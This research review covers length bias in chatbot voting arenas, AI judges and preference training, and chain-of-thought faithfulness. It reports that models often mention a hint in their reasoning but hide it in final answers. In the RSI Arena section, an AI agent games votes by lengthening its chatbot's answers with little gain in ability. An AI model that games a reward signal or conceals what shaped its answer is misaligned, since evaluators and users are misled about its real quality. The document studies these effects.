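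Comparing responses from the same model removes that problem. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared cases where a model acknowledged a hint only in its reasoning with cases where it also did so in its answer. Across all models, the reasoning was of similar length in both kinds of case. If one case of each kind were picked at random, the reasoning from one kind would be longer about 53% of the time. Within individual models, the difference in length was not significant.

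Part of a long chain of reasoning may have little influence on the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each step influenced the model's final answer and looked for the point after which further steps added nothing or made things worse.

| Task | Steps in the chain | Step after which further reasoning stopped helping |
|---|---|---|
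| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 6 | 5 |
| Bracket matching (Dyck-n) | 12 | 9 to 11 |
| Logical deduction (PrOntoQA) | 16 | 11 to 16 |

The point after which steps stopped affecting the answer came roughly the same fraction of the way through the chains, often around four-fifths. If that also holds for much longer chains, those chains would contain more steps that don't affect the answer, but not a larger share. The chains in this study had at most 16 steps, so they are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

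Many users never see the full reasoning. *Lie to Me* used a keyword search to estimate how often models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning and in their final answers. The estimated rates for MiniMax-M2.5 were 93.8% in its reasoning and 9.2% in its final answers. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, they were 89.6% and 1.3%. A reader who saw only the final answers would usually not learn about the hint, even when the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

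## Length in votes between chatbot answers and in training on those votes

Most of the ratings described so far were used only in the studies that collected them. Companies also collect people's judgments of chatbot answers, in much larger numbers, and use them to rank models and train new ones. If those judgments favour length, developers have a reason to make chatbots wordier.

### From votes to rankings and training

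Visitors to Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes determine the site's rankings, developers can test unreleased models there, and the site shares conversations with developers.

Training on preferences starts from the same kind of data. In one common method, developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The reward model is usually a language model modified to produce a single score instead of text. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get higher scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers. With either method, a chatbot can learn to write longer answers because people usually preferred the longer ones.

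Votes on chatbot answers are only indirect evidence about explanations. Voters judge the whole answer, not just the explanation in it, so an answer can win because it is correct or because its code works. Many questions also don't ask for an explanation. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar voting site where about 15% of the questions asked for one, and most of the others asked for analysis, facts, advice or mathematics.

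### The Bradley-Terry model with a length term

Arena turns votes into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every chatbot a skill value:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(skill A − skill B)

Here sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which converts any number into a probability. Two equally skilled models each win 50% of the time, and a model with an advantage of 1 wins 73% of the time. The software finds the skill values that make the recorded votes most probable.

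To control for length, analysts add a term:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(skill A − skill B + g × d)

d = (length A − length B) ÷ (length A + length B)

The coefficient g measures how strongly length predicts votes. Suppose two equally skilled models write answers of 300 and 150 tokens, and g is 0.75 (an illustrative value). Then d is 150 ÷ 450, or 0.33, and g × d is 0.25. The longer answer's chance of winning is sigmoid(0.25), or about 56%.

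Because d is a proportion, a 20-token difference gives a much larger d when both answers are short. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 give 0.02.

The same two models can meet many times, with A's answer much longer than B's in some contests and about as long in others. Each model's skill value is the same in every contest, so if A wins more often when its answer is longer, g rises. The adjusted ranking uses only the skill values, which estimate how the models would do if their answers were equally long.

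### Length compared with formatting

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added this kind of adjustment to its ranking in August 2024 and called it "style control". LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four terms, one for length in tokens and one each for the numbers of list items, headers and bold passages. Each term is a proportional difference like d, rescaled so that 1 means one standard deviation. Huang and colleagues later fitted the same four terms to two rounds of their own votes.

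| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round, 2026 | Huang and colleagues, second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The coefficient of 0.249 is rescaled, so it isn't directly comparable with the g of 0.75 in the example. It means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins an otherwise even contest 56% of the time, compared with 51% for an answer with one standard deviation more list items. The LMSYS post doesn't give the standard deviation of d, but if it were a third, 0.249 would correspond to a g of about 0.75.

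Length mattered most in the 2024 votes. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, and adding length cut it to 0.031. Adding formatting barely changed the coefficient for length, which went from 0.267 to 0.249. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore arose because long answers were more likely to contain them. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

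In the 2026 votes, lists had a larger coefficient than length in the first round but a smaller one in the second. Both fits used few votes (795 and 1,096), so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for length in the first round included zero (−0.036 to 0.370).

A far larger set of votes comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) jointly estimated the effects of 13 features from 127,092 votes on answers in French. The table gives seven of these effects. The last column, calculated from the published changes in odds, shows how often an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature would win an otherwise even contest.

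| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |
| Reading ease (a French formula) | −0.8% (not significant) | 49.8% |
| Grade level (Flesch-Kincaid) | −3.7% (not significant) | 49.1% |

Variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving 50-word window, was a better predictor than length and is almost unrelated to it. The readability formulas added almost nothing, as in the Reddit study, but this sample was large enough to make the result convincing. The researchers warn that varied vocabulary may partly reflect technical terms or a specific topic, and that length, bold text and lists occur together so often that their separate coefficients are unreliable.

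### Whether people still favour longer answers

People still tend to vote for longer answers in recent data. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes that people cast during ordinary conversations with chatbots. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% of them when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

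These raw percentages exaggerate the effect of length, because the better models in that arena tended to write longer answers. Once the fit accounted for which model wrote each answer and how it was formatted, one standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to only about 54%.

Extra length also matters less when answers are already long. In the French votes, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, and by 6.3% among longer ones. Those increases would raise a 50% chance of winning to 59% for the shorter answers and 52% for the longer ones.

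Evidence that people prefer shorter answers is weak. *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (Esposito, 2025) reports that 47% of participants preferred the answers of a search tool whose sample answer had 113 words, while 4% preferred those of ChatGPT, whose sample answer had 466. But Esposito's company owns the search tool. The paper gives the number of participants as "10.000 (est.)", shows the answers to only one question, and reports an average score of 0.2 on a scale that starts at 1. The answers also differed in sources and formatting, so even reliable figures would not isolate the effect of length.

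The votes are better evidence that brevity often does no harm. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the shorter answer won 28% of the decisive votes, and 43% when the two answers were close in length. Those voters didn't necessarily want fewer words, since the shorter answer may have been the correct one.

### AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. In AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking, a language model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Chatbots could score higher by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the difference in length and other features, then calculated the preference with the length difference set to zero. This amounts to dropping g × d from the Bradley-Terry formula above.

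The correction raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control and its own ranking could have been biased towards length. Some earlier research had found that AI judges favoured long answers more than people did, and removing that extra preference would improve the match even if people were biased too.

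Studies from 2026 differ on whether the bias persists. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, and found a length bias below 0.011 in every one. The paper limits this finding to one set of instructions and one definition of the bias.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested how AI judges respond to padding and to missing content. When one answer in a pair had been padded, three judges, including Llama, favoured the longer version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. Claude slightly favoured the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore prefer longer answers when they contain more content and still penalize padding.

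Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that CALM, a set of bias tests for AI judges, pads only the worse of two answers. This can reveal a bias towards padding but not a bias against it. They therefore added a test that pads the better answer, which can reveal only a bias against padding. Claude slightly favoured shorter versions, and a judge with that bias could pass the first test and fail the second.

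Yet longer answers can do very well with AI judges in practice. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, answers twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places better on one dataset and up to 3 places better on another. The study compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote them. But it did not control for the content of the added text, so the longer answers may have ranked better because they gave more medical detail.

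A more detailed answer is not necessarily safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria.

### What models learn from the votes

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and three colleagues reported that much of the gain from training on preferences came from longer answers. A recent example is *RSI Arena*, in which Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train the same base model into a chatbot. People voted on the results, and longer answers tended to win. Each agent then had three days to improve its chatbot using the votes on its answers, without being told about this tendency.

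One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its chatbot's instructions and training examples to encourage longer answers. Another agent used a reward model to choose between versions of its chatbot. By that agent's own measurement, the reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

The table shows three of the ten chatbots before and after the extra training. Ratings are relative to NVIDIA's own chatbot, which was built from the same base model and took part in both rounds. A chatbot rated 100 points higher than another should win 64% of their contests.

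| Agent that trained the chatbot | Median answer (tokens) | Relative rating, unadjusted | Relative rating, with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −386 → −81 | −207 → −35 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −246 → −155 | −160 → −62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | −21 → −93 | +1 → +7 |

The DeepSeek-trained chatbot made the largest gain by writing much longer answers. It gained 305 points without style control and 172 with it, so style control attributes 133 points to length and formatting. Some of the added length was probably useful, since a fifth of its earlier answers had been shorter than 150 characters. But its scores on tests of ability improved only slightly. The Step-trained chatbot gained more than 90 points both with and without style control, and its answers did not get longer.

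Shortening its answers hurt the Astra-trained chatbot in the unadjusted ratings, where it fell 72 points further behind NVIDIA's chatbot. Huang and colleagues write that it "kept its place", but that is true only with style control. These comparisons are rough because each agent ran only once and the two rounds had different questions and numbers of votes.

Developers could also correct for length in training, either by fitting a reward model with a separate length term and rewarding only the rest of the score, or by subtracting a penalty for each extra token. Leading developers appear to have published little about how they correct for length in their current models. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena has shown its style-controlled public ranking by default since May 2025, which makes adding words a less effective way to climb the ranking.

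### When the correction removes real quality

Style control removes everything that goes with length, including real improvements that take more words. If voters don't care about length but prefer answers that give more reasons, and those answers are longer, the fitted g will still be positive. If g is 0.75, a model that usually writes twice as much as its rival loses 0.25 from its advantage in skill, or about 43 points on the usual rating scale, for giving more reasons.

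Scale AI controls for loading time as well as length, and found that people preferred answers that took longer to load, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the result. Slower models may write better answers, and so may models that write longer ones.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between pairs of them. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so no statistical adjustment could reliably have separated the effect of quality from that of length.

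The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones by about as much as they had previously been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs. The excellent documents had won 70.3% of the original comparisons and now won 43.7%. If the rewriting changed only the length, the two results give the contributions of length and quality, in percentage points:

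length = (70.3 − 43.7) ÷ 2 = 13.3

quality = (70.3 + 43.7) ÷ 2 − 50 = 7.0

On this calculation, the excellent documents would win 57% of the time against competing documents of equal length, and about two-thirds of their original advantage was associated with length. The 95% interval for the contribution of quality is wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points.

A model that has to write a longer legal document may add useful analysis, in which case the figure of 13.3 partly reflects better quality. If it mostly added padding that annoyed the lawyers, the true preference for length could be even larger. The original comparisons also don't look like a simple preference for more words, because the better document won between 64% and 71% of the time whether it was a few hundred words longer or more than a thousand.

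One way to evaluate a correction is to check whether it brings a ranking closer to the results of ability tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the French ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many such tests, using the 38 models that appeared in both.

| Version of the ranking | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
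| Unadjusted | 0.72 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.70 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.64 |

The full adjustment also lowered the correlation on five of six more specialised tests. None of these drops is statistically reliable, so they don't prove that the correction removed real quality, but they are no evidence that it made votes a better measure of the models' ability. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, style control left the correlation between votes and tests almost unchanged, at 0.72 compared with 0.73. Tests of ability are an imperfect standard too, because many check only the final answer and not how well a model explains it.

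Style control can greatly change a model's rank. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings with and without style control side by side. They also propose an experiment in which an arena randomly adds or removes formatting without changing the content of the answers.
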